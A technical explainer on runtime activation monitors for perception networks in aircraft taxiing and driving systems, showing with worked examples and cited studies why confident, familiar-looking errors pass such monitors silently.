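# Confident perception errors that activation-pattern monitors accept as familiar

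## Perception networks, runtime monitors and closed-loop proofs

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, usually camera images or lidar scans, into an estimate that a machine can act on, such as the class of an object or the vehicle's own position. Self-driving cars, drones and experimental aircraft systems use these networks because nobody knows how to write by hand a rule for turning pixels into positions. The networks are sometimes wrong, so engineers add a runtime monitor, a second program that accepts or rejects each output while the vehicle is moving. An activation monitor compares the values inside the network with those seen in training and raises an alarm when they look different. It accepts some wrong outputs, called silent errors, because the internal values that accompany them look ordinary.

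TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that helps to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it points. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) added a guard that rejects an image when values inside the network match patterns linked to large errors. In their data, the guard accepted 844 images that showed the aircraft in the outermost bands of the taxiway. On 223 of them, a little over a quarter, the network placed the aircraft in the centre band. The centre band ends 1.6 metres from the line and the outermost bands begin at 4.8 metres, according to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), so each of those estimates was off by at least 3.2 metres. Boeing's main requirement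 for the system was to stay within 1.5 metres of the line, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

(This guard looks for known signs of trouble. Most activation monitors work the other way round and look for the absence of known signs of normality. The silent error is the same in both designs.)

### The control loop and what a proof about it concludes

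The parts of such a system form a circle. A sensor takes an image, the perception network turns the image into an estimate, the controller turns the estimate into a command, and the vehicle moves, which changes what the sensor sees next. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, simulated a taxiing Cessna with this structure. Their controller sets the turning rate *u* by a one-line formula:

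*u* = tan(−0.74 *p̂* − 0.44 *θ̂*)

Here *p̂* is the estimated distance from the centre line and *θ̂* is the estimated heading error. The formula does not include the true distance or heading, so if the network returns zero for both estimates, the command is zero and the aircraft holds its course wherever it is.

Many errors are soon corrected because a new image arrives a moment later, but an error that depends on the vehicle's position can persist. From one starting point in the simulation, the network mistook a painted strip at the side of the runway for the centre line, and the controller steered the aircraft towards the strip and off the runway. When the researchers covered the strip with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied normally.

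A closed-loop proof is a mathematical argument about this whole loop. It shows that a vehicle which starts in a set of safe states, for instance every position within 8 metres of the line, never leaves that set. To prove this, one often shows that from any state in the set, and for any estimate the network might return there, the resulting command and motion leave the vehicle in the set after one step. If that holds for every state in the set, the vehicle also stays in the set at all later steps.

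The difficulty in a closed-loop proof is covering any estimate that the network might return. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that such proofs become intractable when the sensor produces images. A proof can avoid this problem by making an assumption about the estimate instead, typically that it never differs from the true state by more than a stated amount, ε.

Chakraborty and Bansal's results illustrate how much a proof can depend on such an assumption. They computed the set of starting states from which the aircraft eventually leaves the runway, once with the real network and once with an imaginary network that always returns the true state. The unsafe set for the imaginary network lay inside the unsafe set for the real one. A proof assuming perfect perception would therefore classify some starting states as safe even though the simulated aircraft leaves the runway from them when it uses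 the real network.

### Layers, neurons, activations and scores

A neural network is made of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights set during training, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. One common function, the ReLU, returns zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise, so each neuron is either "off" or "on". An activation pattern is the list of values, or of on/off states, that a chosen group of neurons takes for one input. The version of TaxiNet that Păsăreanu and colleagues studied has 24 layers, and the three that feed its output layer have 100, 50 and 10 neurons.

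A network that sorts inputs into classes also produces a confidence score. Its last layer gives one raw number per class, called a logit, and a formula called softmax rescales the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

score of class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Softmax turns logits of 6, 1 and 0 into a score of about 0.99 for the first class, without using the correct answer. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that softmax is only a normalisation and often yields overconfident predictions. A confident error is a wrong output with a high score. The original TaxiNet has no such score because it outputs two plain numbers.

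### Why engineers add a monitor and a fallback

Ferreira and colleagues argue that perception networks need monitoring while they run because of how they are developed. Developers train them on examples and never write a specification, so there is nothing exact to verify the code against, and there are far too many possible images to test. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys monitors that run alongside the network without changing it, and groups them by whether they read its input, internal values or output.

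An alarm is useful only if the system responds to it. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, a later version of the taxiing study, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) let the normal controller steer while the detector outputs 0 and switch to a fallback when it outputs 1. One of their fallbacks takes the position from a simulated GPS signal instead of the camera, and another slows the aircraft a little with every alarm until it sees a safe image or stops. Fallbacks can also be risky, and Ferreira and colleagues mention emergency braking on a highway and handing control to a human driver when the situation calls for a fast reaction.

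A fallback, however good, does not help with a silent error, because the detector outputs 0 and the system does not switch to the fallback. The normal controller keeps steering by the wrong estimate.

### Four outcomes and three rates

Every output is right or wrong, and the monitor either accepts or rejects it.

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | correct acceptance | false alarm |
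| **Output wrong** | silent error | caught error |

Three rates summarise the table:

- Error recall is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor rejects: caught errors ÷ (caught errors + silent errors).
- The false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the monitor rejects: false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct acceptances).
- The accepted error rate is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong: silent errors ÷ (silent errors + correct acceptances).

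For the two outermost bands in TaxiNet, the network put 325 of 1,027 images in the right band and 702 in a wrong one. The guard rejected 8 of the 325 and 175 of the 702. Error recall is 175/702, or 25%, and the false alarm rate is 8/325, or 2.5%. Of the 844 images that the guard accepted, the network had put 527 in a wrong band, an accepted error rate of 62%. These figures illustrate how to calculate the rates better than they measure the guard's performance. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the network does best on the centre line, probably because most of its training images came from there, and they built the guard to catch errors above 1 metre or 5 degrees, not wrong bands as such.

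A monitor can score well on one rate and badly on another. If a network is wrong once in a thousand outputs and its monitor never raises an alarm, the accepted error rate is only 0.1%, but error recall is zero. A monitor that rejects everything has perfect recall, but the vehicle always runs on its fallback. A single rate therefore gives little information about a monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports three cells of the table as shares of all inputs: caught errors as "safety gain", silent errors as "residual hazard" and false alarms as "availability cost".

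### Model scope and the in-distribution set

The table is based on the assumption that a monitor should separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. Much of the research on monitors has a different goal, and *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives definitions that distinguish the two.

Let 𝒳 be the set of all possible inputs. For an input *x*, write Ω(*x*) for the true answer and *f*(*x*) for the network's output. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the network is correct:

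𝒟_f = { *x* ∈ 𝒳 : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) }

A perfect monitor would accept every input in 𝒟_f and reject all others. Nobody can build one directly, because that requires knowing Ω(*x*) at runtime, and the network is needed only because Ω(*x*) is unknown then.

The second set, 𝒟_ID, contains the inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data. A perfect out-of-distribution detector accepts every input in 𝒟_ID and rejects all others. The set depends on the task and the training data but not on *f*, so two networks with different weights, trained on the same images, share one 𝒟_ID but usually have different model scopes. A perfect detector would therefore accept or reject the same images for both networks, including images that only one of them gets wrong.

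Out-of-distribution detectors flag inputs unlike the training data, in the hope that these are roughly the inputs the network gets wrong. Networks do tend to perform worse on such inputs, but they can also get unfamiliar inputs right and familiar ones wrong.

A network handles some inputs correctly even though they lie outside its training distribution. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and found that a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and to 37.9% at a factor of 4. It is unclear at which factor the images stop being in-distribution, but a detector with its threshold set below 2 will raise false alarms on many images that the network classifies correctly.

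The network gets other inputs wrong even though they resemble its training data. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would accept all of these in-distribution errors, and they are common. Ferreira and colleagues put the best classifier on the ImageNet benchmark at close to 91% accuracy, so it misclassifies roughly one image in eleven, on test images that researchers treat as coming from the same distribution as the training images.

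"In-distribution" describes where an input comes from, while "familiar" means that the monitor accepts the input's activation pattern. The two can differ because a real monitor can accept an out-of-distribution input by mistake. Dario and colleagues argue that an engineer cannot tell from odd internal values whether the input was strange or the network misread a normal one. They would therefore judge any monitor that reads internal values by whether the network's outputs were correct, and leave the in-distribution question to monitors that check the input itself. That seems right here, because the controller acts on the output, and a wrong output does the same harm wherever the image came from.

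For a network that estimates a position, requiring *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) is too strict, because the estimate always has some error. Ferreira and colleagues note that someone has to choose a threshold. If the threshold is the ε of a closed-loop proof, the model scope becomes the set of inputs on which the proof's assumption holds. However, whether an error exceeds a threshold does not determine whether an accident follows. Chakraborty and colleagues found states where the taxiing network's error was large but the aircraft stayed on the runway, and states where the error was smaller but the aircraft ended up off it.

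### Confident and familiar

Confidence, which describes the network's score, is different from familiarity, which is the monitor's verdict on the activation pattern. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain that a check on internal features tests whether they lie far from those seen in training, while a check on the score tests whether the network is uncertain about which label to assign.

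Suppose a traffic-sign classifier reads an 80 sign as a 30. If it gives "30" a score of 0.99 but the activation pattern resembles nothing from training, an activation monitor catches the error. If the scores are 0.55 for "30" and 0.44 for "80", and the pattern resembles those of many training signs, the monitor accepts the error, but a simple threshold on the score would catch it. Both checks catch an error with a low score and an unfamiliar pattern, but they both miss a confident error that looks familiar, with a score of 0.99 and a pattern typical of real 30 signs.

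Networks that output no confidence score can also make errors that look confident. Chakraborty and colleagues trained five versions of the taxiing network from different starting weights and treated disagreement among them as a warning. In one region of the state space, the five "confidently" agreed on wrong estimates, and near the middle they disagreed where there was no failure. An activation monitor accepts any error whose activation pattern is familiar, and adding a check on the confidence score does not help when the error is also confident.

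## How an activation monitor decides that an input is familiar

The two main kinds of activation monitor record either which neurons were on or off for the training data or the range of values each neuron took. Most later designs adjust one of these. Both kinds accept far more patterns than the training data produced, and how many more depends on choices that engineers make largely to keep false alarms down.

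### Recording which neurons are on

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, watch a ReLU layer close to the network's output, because neurons there tend to respond to high-level features. They write 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each that is off, so a layer of 40 neurons turns every image into a string of 40 bits. They build the monitor after training and leave the network itself unchanged:

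1. Run all the training images through the network again.
2. Whenever the network classifies an image correctly, add its bit string to a set kept for that class. Ignore the misclassified images.
3. Enlarge each set by adding every string that differs from a recorded one in at most γ bits.

At run time, the network classifies a new image, say as a car, and the monitor raises an alarm if the image's bit string is not in the set for cars. In one of the paper's illustrations, the network classifies a scooter as a car, and the monitor raises an alarm because no car in the training data produced that pattern. The monitor has to use the predicted class because the true class is unknown. A scooter misclassified as a car would therefore pass if its pattern were in the set for cars.

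The number of bits in which two strings differ is their Hamming distance. Writing pat(*x*) for the bit string of input *x*, the definition of the set for class *c* is:

Z_c^0 = { pat(*x*) : *x* is a training input of class *c* that the network classifies as *c* }

Z_c^γ = Z_c^(γ−1) ∪ { *p* : *p* differs in exactly one bit from some member of Z_c^(γ−1) }

The paper's name for Z_c^γ is the "comfort zone" of the class.

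Such sets can become huge, so Cheng and colleagues store them in binary decision diagrams, which are a kind of flowchart for bit strings. Each node tests one bit, and branches that continue in the same way share their nodes, so a small diagram can hold a huge set. Looking up a string takes at most one test per neuron, no matter how many strings the set contains.

The diagrams also make the set easy to enlarge. Suppose a layer has three neurons and training produced only the pattern 001 for some class. To enlarge the set by one bit, the algorithm frees each bit in turn, which gives −01, 0−1 and 00−, where the dash can be 0 or 1. These stand for the pairs {001, 101}, {001, 011} and {001, 000}. Their union is {000, 001, 011, 101}, so the monitor now accepts four of the eight possible patterns, although it recorded only one. With γ = 2 it accepts every pattern except 110, and with γ = 3 it accepts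 everything.

In a layer of 40 neurons, the monitor accepts 41 strings for each recorded string at γ = 1 and 821 at γ = 2, a tiny fraction of the roughly one trillion possible strings. But a training set contributes thousands of recorded strings, and each string is coarse, because a neuron counts as 1 whether its activation is 0.01 or 50.

The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, the researchers monitor only the neurons that most affect the class's score, which they find by differentiating the score with respect to each neuron's value. For the layer just before the output, this derivative is usually the connecting weight. In their traffic-sign experiment, they built a monitor for the stop sign alone and monitored a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer. The remaining 63 could take any values without causing an alarm.

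### Recording ranges of values

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, keep the neurons' actual values instead of reducing them to on and off. They aim to detect novel inputs, meaning inputs from classes the network was not trained on. For each class, they record the watched layer's values on the correctly classified training inputs, so that each input becomes a point with one coordinate per neuron. They group these points with k-means clustering, a standard method that gathers points around a chosen number of centres, and increase the number of clusters until the fit improves by less than a set fraction, τ. The lowest and highest values of each neuron within a cluster define a box, which is a rectangle in two dimensions and the equivalent shape in higher dimensions.

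At run time the monitor accepts a prediction if the new point lies inside any of the predicted class's boxes, and rejects it otherwise. Each box stores only two numbers per neuron, no matter how many training images went into it. When Henzinger and colleagues tried to build the on/off monitor for a layer of 84 neurons, they ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 gigabytes, while their own monitor handled the same network.

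Their paper includes a worked example with two neurons, nine training inputs and one cluster for each of two unnamed classes, called A and B here.

| Class | Recorded values (neuron 1, neuron 2) | Box for neuron 1 | Box for neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48) | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
| B | (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39) | 0 to 0.04 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

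If the network predicts class B and the two neurons have the values 0.03 and 0.35, the monitor accepts the prediction. If the values are 0.40 and 0.48, the monitor rejects it, even though a training input of class A produced those same values.

### Empty corners

The monitor accepts the point (0.04, 0.39) because it is the upper right corner of B's box, but no training input came close to producing both values at once. The limit of 0.04 comes from an input whose second value was 0.30, and the limit of 0.39 from an input whose first value was 0. The box records the range of each neuron's values but not which values occurred together.

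Real inputs can land in such a corner. All nine recorded points fit the formulas

*h*₁ = ReLU(−0.2 *x*₁ + 0.8 *x*₂) and *h*₂ = ReLU(0.3 *x*₁ + 0.6 *x*₂),

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two input numbers. The input (0.8, 0.25), which is not in the training data, gives exactly *h*₁ = 0.04 and *h*₂ = 0.39. If the network labels it B, the monitor accepts the label, whether or not B is right. Of the eight corners of the two boxes, only three coincide with a recorded point.

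The share of empty corners grows very quickly with the number of neurons. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, define a corner as the small region where every neuron is within a margin δ of its lowest or highest recorded value. A monitor with *k* boxes over *d* neurons has *k* · 2^*d* corners. They monitored 40 neurons in a network for handwritten digits, and a single box over that many neurons has about 1.1 trillion corners. The usual training set for that task contains 60,000 images, and each image can occupy at most one corner, so at least 18 million corners are empty for every occupied one.

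The number of empty corners matters less than how the network handles values from them. The researchers picked 1,000 empty corners, drew ten points from each and fed them into the layers after the monitored one. Many points received a high confidence score, so an input that produced such values would pass both the activation monitor and a check on the score.

These points were internal values, and it is less clear how often a camera image would produce them. The researchers searched for such images by changing existing ones step by step. One search turned a handwritten 1, which the network had read correctly, into an image that fell in a chosen corner and that the network read as a 4. The search often had difficulty when δ was small, and the researchers could not say whether suitable images existed. They then retrained only the layers after the monitored one, so that points from empty corners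 would give all ten digits a score of about 0.1. This kept the monitor valid and left accuracy on test images practically unchanged (98.80% before, 98.84% after). The retraining probably also helps with neighbouring corners, but a trillion corners are too many to check individually.

Clustering reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Several small boxes fit the recorded points more closely than one large box, but each still has corners. Henzinger and colleagues also tried "octagons", which add diagonal limits for every pair of neurons and so cut off some of the corners. Boxes over four layers detected more novel inputs than octagons over one layer, raised fewer false alarms and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

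### What an alarm proves and what acceptance does not

Both constructions give a guarantee that statistical detectors usually lack. The accepted set for a class contains every pattern the builders recorded from correctly classified training inputs of that class, so a pattern outside the set came from none of those inputs. With the on/off monitor, a rejected pattern also differs by more than γ bits from every pattern those inputs produced. Cheng and colleagues call this a "sure guarantee" and argue that it makes certification easier than a probability would, because road data will probably differ from test data and a probability measured on the test data may then no longer apply.

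An alarm proves that the activation pattern is new, but acceptance does not prove that the pattern is old or that the output is correct.

Henzinger and colleagues state that their monitor always accepts the network's prediction for an input used to build the monitor. They say that the boxes have converged when no further input of a known class would enlarge them. According to their second proposition, the monitor then accepts every correct prediction, so a rejection means that the input does not belong to the predicted class.

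The two halves of the second proposition are logically equivalent. Of the four outcomes, the proposition rules out false alarms, but it puts no limit on silent errors. A monitor with infinitely large boxes satisfies both propositions. It accepts every input, including all its training inputs, so it never raises an alarm, and no new input can enlarge its boxes.

The paper acknowledges that "we cannot conclude" whether a point inside the boundaries belongs to the same class as the values that the box encloses. It explains that "an abstraction loses the direct link to the inputs it was created for", where the abstraction is the set of boxes. It suggests running a different novelty detector alongside the monitor to catch inputs that fall inside a box but should not.

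Convergence is also hard to establish because it must hold for every possible input of the known classes, including inputs nobody has collected. The researchers simulated it by adding the test images of the known classes to the boxes and running the monitor on those same images. This necessarily removed the false alarms, because the boxes already included those images. For German traffic signs, the training set had fewer than 1,000 images per class, which the researchers found too few for the boxes to converge sufficiently.

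They expect the monitor to catch errors anyway because they assume that, in layers near the output, inputs of the same class produce similar values and inputs of different classes produce different ones. If so, a wrongly accepted input should have no recorded points near it, and smaller or better placed boxes should exclude it. But if a wrong output comes with values just like those of correct ones, no finer set of boxes will separate them.

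A box can also guarantee that the network's output avoids certain values. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a proof that starts at the monitored layer instead of at the image. It shows that the later layers never turn any point in the box into an output on a list of dangerous outputs. This is much easier than reasoning about all possible images, and the monitor checks the proof's premise, that the values lie in the box, while the vehicle runs. For a network that outputs a steering angle, such a proof might rule out any angle above 30 degrees on accepted images. But the list doesn't include the scenes the outputs came from, so the proof can't distinguish a ten-degree left turn on a road where it is correct from the same turn on a road where it is wrong.

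### Tuning against false alarms

A monitor that accepted only the recorded patterns would raise far too many alarms, because ordinary new images rarely repeat an old pattern exactly. Cheng and colleagues therefore choose γ on validation images, which are labelled images kept out of training. They increase γ step by step until an alarm is reasonably likely to coincide with a misclassification. They report these figures for handwritten digits and for their stop-sign monitor:

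| γ | Digits: images that raise an alarm | Digits: alarms that fall on a wrong output | Stop sign: images that raise an alarm | Stop sign: alarms that fall on a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | not reported | not reported | 4.58% | 54.54% |

As γ increases, alarms become rarer and more often justified, but the monitor also catches fewer errors. Each set of accepted patterns contains the one before it, so raising γ can only turn rejections into acceptances, whether the network's classification was right or wrong. In 10,000 digit images, going from γ = 0 to γ = 2 reduces false alarms from about 684 to 41 and caught errors from about 82 to 19, out of 119 errors in total.

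Engineers can enlarge the boxes in several ways. One is to stretch every interval by a fixed proportion. Henzinger and colleagues show how to choose that proportion by calculating, for each point outside the boxes, how much a box would have to grow to include it. In an experiment with five known and five unknown digits, a factor of 0.09 was just enough to remove all false alarms. For the traffic signs, where training data were scarce, they enlarged the boxes by 10% and used a higher τ, which stops the clustering earlier and leaves fewer, larger boxes.

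Additional training data can also widen the boxes but never narrow them, so a single odd training image can stretch a box permanently. This is one reason to leave out misclassified images, and Henzinger and colleagues found that doing so reduced the number of wrong predictions that the monitor accepted.

The monitor can also be made stricter by checking several layers and accepting an input only when the values fit in all of them. On the digits, this mainly added justified alarms, especially when the network had been trained on only a few of the ten classes.

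The pressure towards wider sets comes from how fast a vehicle processes images. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes a 1% false alarm rate as unacceptable for autonomous driving. At ten images per second, the rate in an example in the 2023 tutorial, a camera system would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average. If each one triggered a fallback such as braking, the car would be unusable.

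### Monitors that stay quiet near the training data

Cheng met this problem on a laboratory race track, where small changes in daylight were enough to set off a monitor. He responded by building the tolerance into the construction. For each training input, his algorithm considers all the ways of changing each input number by at most Δ, and it calculates a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u* on the value that each watched neuron could then take. (It can also start from the values of an earlier layer instead of the raw input.)

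For a box monitor, the algorithm stretches the box to include these bounds. For an on/off monitor with its threshold at zero, it writes 1 if the lower bound *l* is above zero, 0 if the upper bound *u* is zero or below, and a dash ("don't care") if the neuron could end up on either side. The string 1−−0 adds the patterns 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110 to the set. Because the bounds are worst-case estimates, provably no input within Δ of a training input can trigger an alarm.

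In a laboratory test with a network that planned the vehicle's path from camera images, the false alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor still detected about as many of the conditions that were missing from the training data, such as darkness, ice on the track or a construction site. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever raised an alarm.

The theorem guarantees that the monitor will accept an input changed by less than Δ, even if the change leads the network to a wrong output. Attackers make this kind of change when they add faint noise to an image to fool a network.

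Cheng's paper also describes a finer code with two bits per neuron. Three thresholds divide each neuron's values into four intervals, and the monitor records which combinations of intervals occurred. Depending on the thresholds, this scheme can reproduce the on/off monitor, reproduce a single box, or distinguish combinations that both would treat as the same.

### Gaussian intervals and votes

In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues replace the lowest and highest values with a statistical range. For each class and neuron, they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the recorded values and use the interval from μ − 2σ to μ + 2σ. If the values follow a bell curve, this interval contains about 95% of them.

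If each interval covers 95% of a neuron's values on ordinary inputs, an average of one neuron in twenty will lie outside its interval on such an input. With 40 independent neurons, only 0.95^40, or about 13%, of ordinary inputs would have every value inside. The monitor therefore counts how many neurons are within their intervals and rejects the input if the count is below a threshold. When the monitor covers several layers, it rejects the input if any layer has a count below its threshold.

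A few extreme training images no longer stretch the range very far, but the monitor loses the one-way guarantee. It can reject one of its own training inputs, so an alarm does not prove that the pattern is new. Because it treats each neuron separately, it also has the empty-corner problem and cannot detect an odd combination of individually normal values. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by clustering the values first, as the box monitor does, and then fitting the intervals within each cluster.

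Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, keep the lowest and highest values but replace the yes-or-no answer with a count:

score(*x*) = the smallest number of values outside their limits, over all boxes of the predicted class

The monitor also uses boxes for convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. For each filter, it records only the lowest response, the highest response and the share of positions where the filter is on, because tracking every position separately would make it too sensitive to where an object appears. The additional layers give an unusual input more chances to exceed a limit. But a point in an empty corner of a box still scores zero, the most normal score possible, and any threshold above zero also accepts some points outside the boxes.

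### Monitoring object detectors

The methods so far assume one prediction per image, but an object detector draws a rectangle around each object it finds. For the runway detector in their landing study, Dario and colleagues apply the box monitor to each rectangle separately. To build the monitor, they collect the logits of correct detections in the training images, divide them into clusters and fit a box to each cluster. *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, by Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, also extends a monitor for classifiers to object detection.

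A check on each rectangle has nothing to examine when the detector misses an object entirely, and it can accept a rectangle in an absurd place if the internal values look normal. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a complementary check that doesn't use the internal values. It divides the image into regions and records the attributes of the labelled objects that appear in each region in the training data. It raises an alarm if a detected object has a location or size that is not on record. By comparing successive frames, it can also detect when an object suddenly disappears or changes its label.

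## Why wrong outputs can look familiar to the monitor

An activation monitor can accept a wrong output because its set of accepted activation patterns is too coarse and includes patterns that never occurred with a correct output. More clusters or a better distance measure can fix this. The monitor can also accept a wrong output because a correct and a wrong output have the same activations, so any set that accepts the correct one also accepts the wrong one.

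### Misses that a finer set removes

Empty box corners and a large γ both make an accepted set coarse. So does a single box around two separate groups of recorded points, because it also covers the gap between them. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues illustrate this case and an example of empty corners in which two neurons rise and fall together. The recorded points then form a narrow slanted ellipse, and a point with a high value for one neuron and a low value for the other lies well outside the ellipse but can still fall inside the box.

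The Mahalanobis distance catches this outsider because it takes the correlation between neurons into account:

*d*(*z*) = √( (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ) )

Here *z* is the list of activations, μ is the mean of the recorded lists, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) both pass a check that allows each neuron to be up to two standard deviations from its mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 1.5 and 6.7.

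On/off monitors record whether each neuron is on but not how strongly, although later layers can turn different strengths into different outputs. A monitor that records the activation values could still distinguish two inputs with the same on/off pattern.

### Misses that no set removes

Let *h*(*x*) be the activations at the watched layer and *g* the computation in the later layers, so that the network's estimate is *f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)). Now suppose that two scenes, with images *x*₁ and *x*₂ and true states *s*₁ and *s*₂, produce the same activation values at that layer, so that *h*(*x*₁) = *h*(*x*₂).

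1. The later layers receive the same numbers for both scenes, so the network gives both the same estimate, *ŝ*.
2. If *ŝ* were within ε of both true states, then |*s*₁ − *s*₂| ≤ |*s*₁ − *ŝ*| + |*ŝ* − *s*₂| ≤ 2ε.
3. So if the true states differ by more than 2ε, the estimate breaks the bound in at least one of the scenes.
4. A monitor that reads only *h*(*x*) receives the same numbers for both scenes too, so it accepts both or rejects both.

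If the monitor accepts the estimates for both scenes, it lets through at least one silent error. Rejecting both prevents that but raises a false alarm whenever one of the estimates was right.

For example, suppose an aircraft on the centre line and another 5 metres from it produce the same activations, and the error bound ε is 1.5 metres. An estimate of 0 is correct for the first aircraft but 5 metres off for the second. An estimate of 2.5 metres minimises the worst-case error, but it is 2.5 metres off for both aircraft, which exceeds the bound. This may be close to what happened when the simulated Cessna's network mistook a painted side strip for the centre line.

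This argument assumes almost nothing about neural networks except that the later layers get all their input from the watched layer, which is false if some connections skip over it. When this assumption holds, adding later layers to the monitor or checking against the predicted class does not help, because *h*(*x*) determines both the later layers' values and the class. The same reasoning applies to the image itself. If two places produce the same picture, no program that sees only the picture can distinguish them. Roboticists call this problem perceptual aliasing.

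### Feature collapse

Feature collapse is a close counterpart in neural network research. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, describe it as happening when a network gives out-of-distribution inputs the features of in-distribution ones. They explain that checks based on distance or density can then fail, because the new input's features are close to those of training inputs.

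They demonstrated this with networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. For each picture, they estimated how densely the training points lie around its activations. In two older designs, LeNet and VGG-16, the densities for clothing overlapped with those for digits. The overlap disappeared in a ResNet-18 that they had trained with a constraint on how much its layers can shrink or stretch distances:

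*K*_L · *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ≤ ‖*h*(*x*₁) − *h*(*x*₂)‖ ≤ *K*_U · *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂)

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit keeps similar inputs together. If the lower limit holds for every pair of images, two different images cannot have identical activations.

Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, points out that the distance *d* should measure differences in meaning, not in pixels, and that such a measure is hard to define. Two runway photographs may differ only in the position of a thin line. If *d* measures pixel differences, the photographs are close, so the upper limit forces their activations to be close too, even if the aircraft's positions are metres apart.

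Feature collapse mostly concerns strange inputs, whereas the shared-activation argument applies equally to two ordinary ones. Mukhoti and colleagues report one result about ordinary inputs. Their training data included ambiguous digits with more than one plausible label, and the density check could not separate these from clear digits, even in the constrained network, which makes sense because the ambiguous digits were familiar from training. A single label for such a digit will still sometimes be wrong, and Mukhoti and colleagues detect the ambiguity from the spread of the softmax scores rather than from the density.

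Why would a network give different things the same activations? Valentin's explanation is that it has not learned to map them differently and may have no incentive to do so. The thesis uses a network that estimates an aircraft's sideways offset and heading on a runway, and it proposes a test for collapse:

1. Remove the tenth of the images with the largest offsets and the tenth with the smallest, and train the network on the rest.
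2. Find the interval that contains 98% of the network's internal values for the offset on the training images.
3. Show the network the removed images. It passes if at most 2% of their values fall inside the interval.

A network that fails represents some extreme positions with values it also uses for ordinary ones, so a monitor that checked the same interval would accept them.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a version of the incentive argument for classifiers. They consider a network whose training images all come from one domain, such as X-rays. Knowing that an image is an X-ray would help to reject a photograph of a cat, but it does not help to tell one disease from another. In an idealised account of training, the network chooses its internal representation *z* to minimise

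*L* = *I*(*x*; *z*) − β · *I*(*z*; *y*)

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity carries about another. The formula penalises the information *z* retains about the image *x* and rewards the information it carries about the class *y*. Yang and colleagues assume that the features which identify the domain are independent of those which identify the class. Retaining domain information then increases the penalty without increasing the reward, so the best representation contains no domain information.

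The paper acknowledges that real training does not compress this thoroughly, so "inevitable" in its abstract is too strong for a practical network. But the effect does appear in experiments. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of medical images, detectors on networks trained with such images still accepted 53% of handwritten digits. Starting from a network pretrained on varied photographs did not solve the problem, because fine-tuning on the single domain removed much of what the network had learned about domains.

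### The check against the predicted class

Activation monitors compare an input with training inputs of the predicted class, which sounds like an independent check on the label. For a confident error it is often not very independent. In a typical classifier, the logit of class *k* is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it:

*z*ₖ = Σⱼ *w*ₖⱼ *h*ⱼ + *b*ₖ

A class's logit is large when neurons with large positive weights for that class are strongly active. If a network confidently classifies an 80 sign as a 30, the image has probably activated the neurons that real 30 signs activate. A monitor on that layer then checks whether the activation pattern is typical of a 30, and the pattern is typical in the neurons that produced the label.

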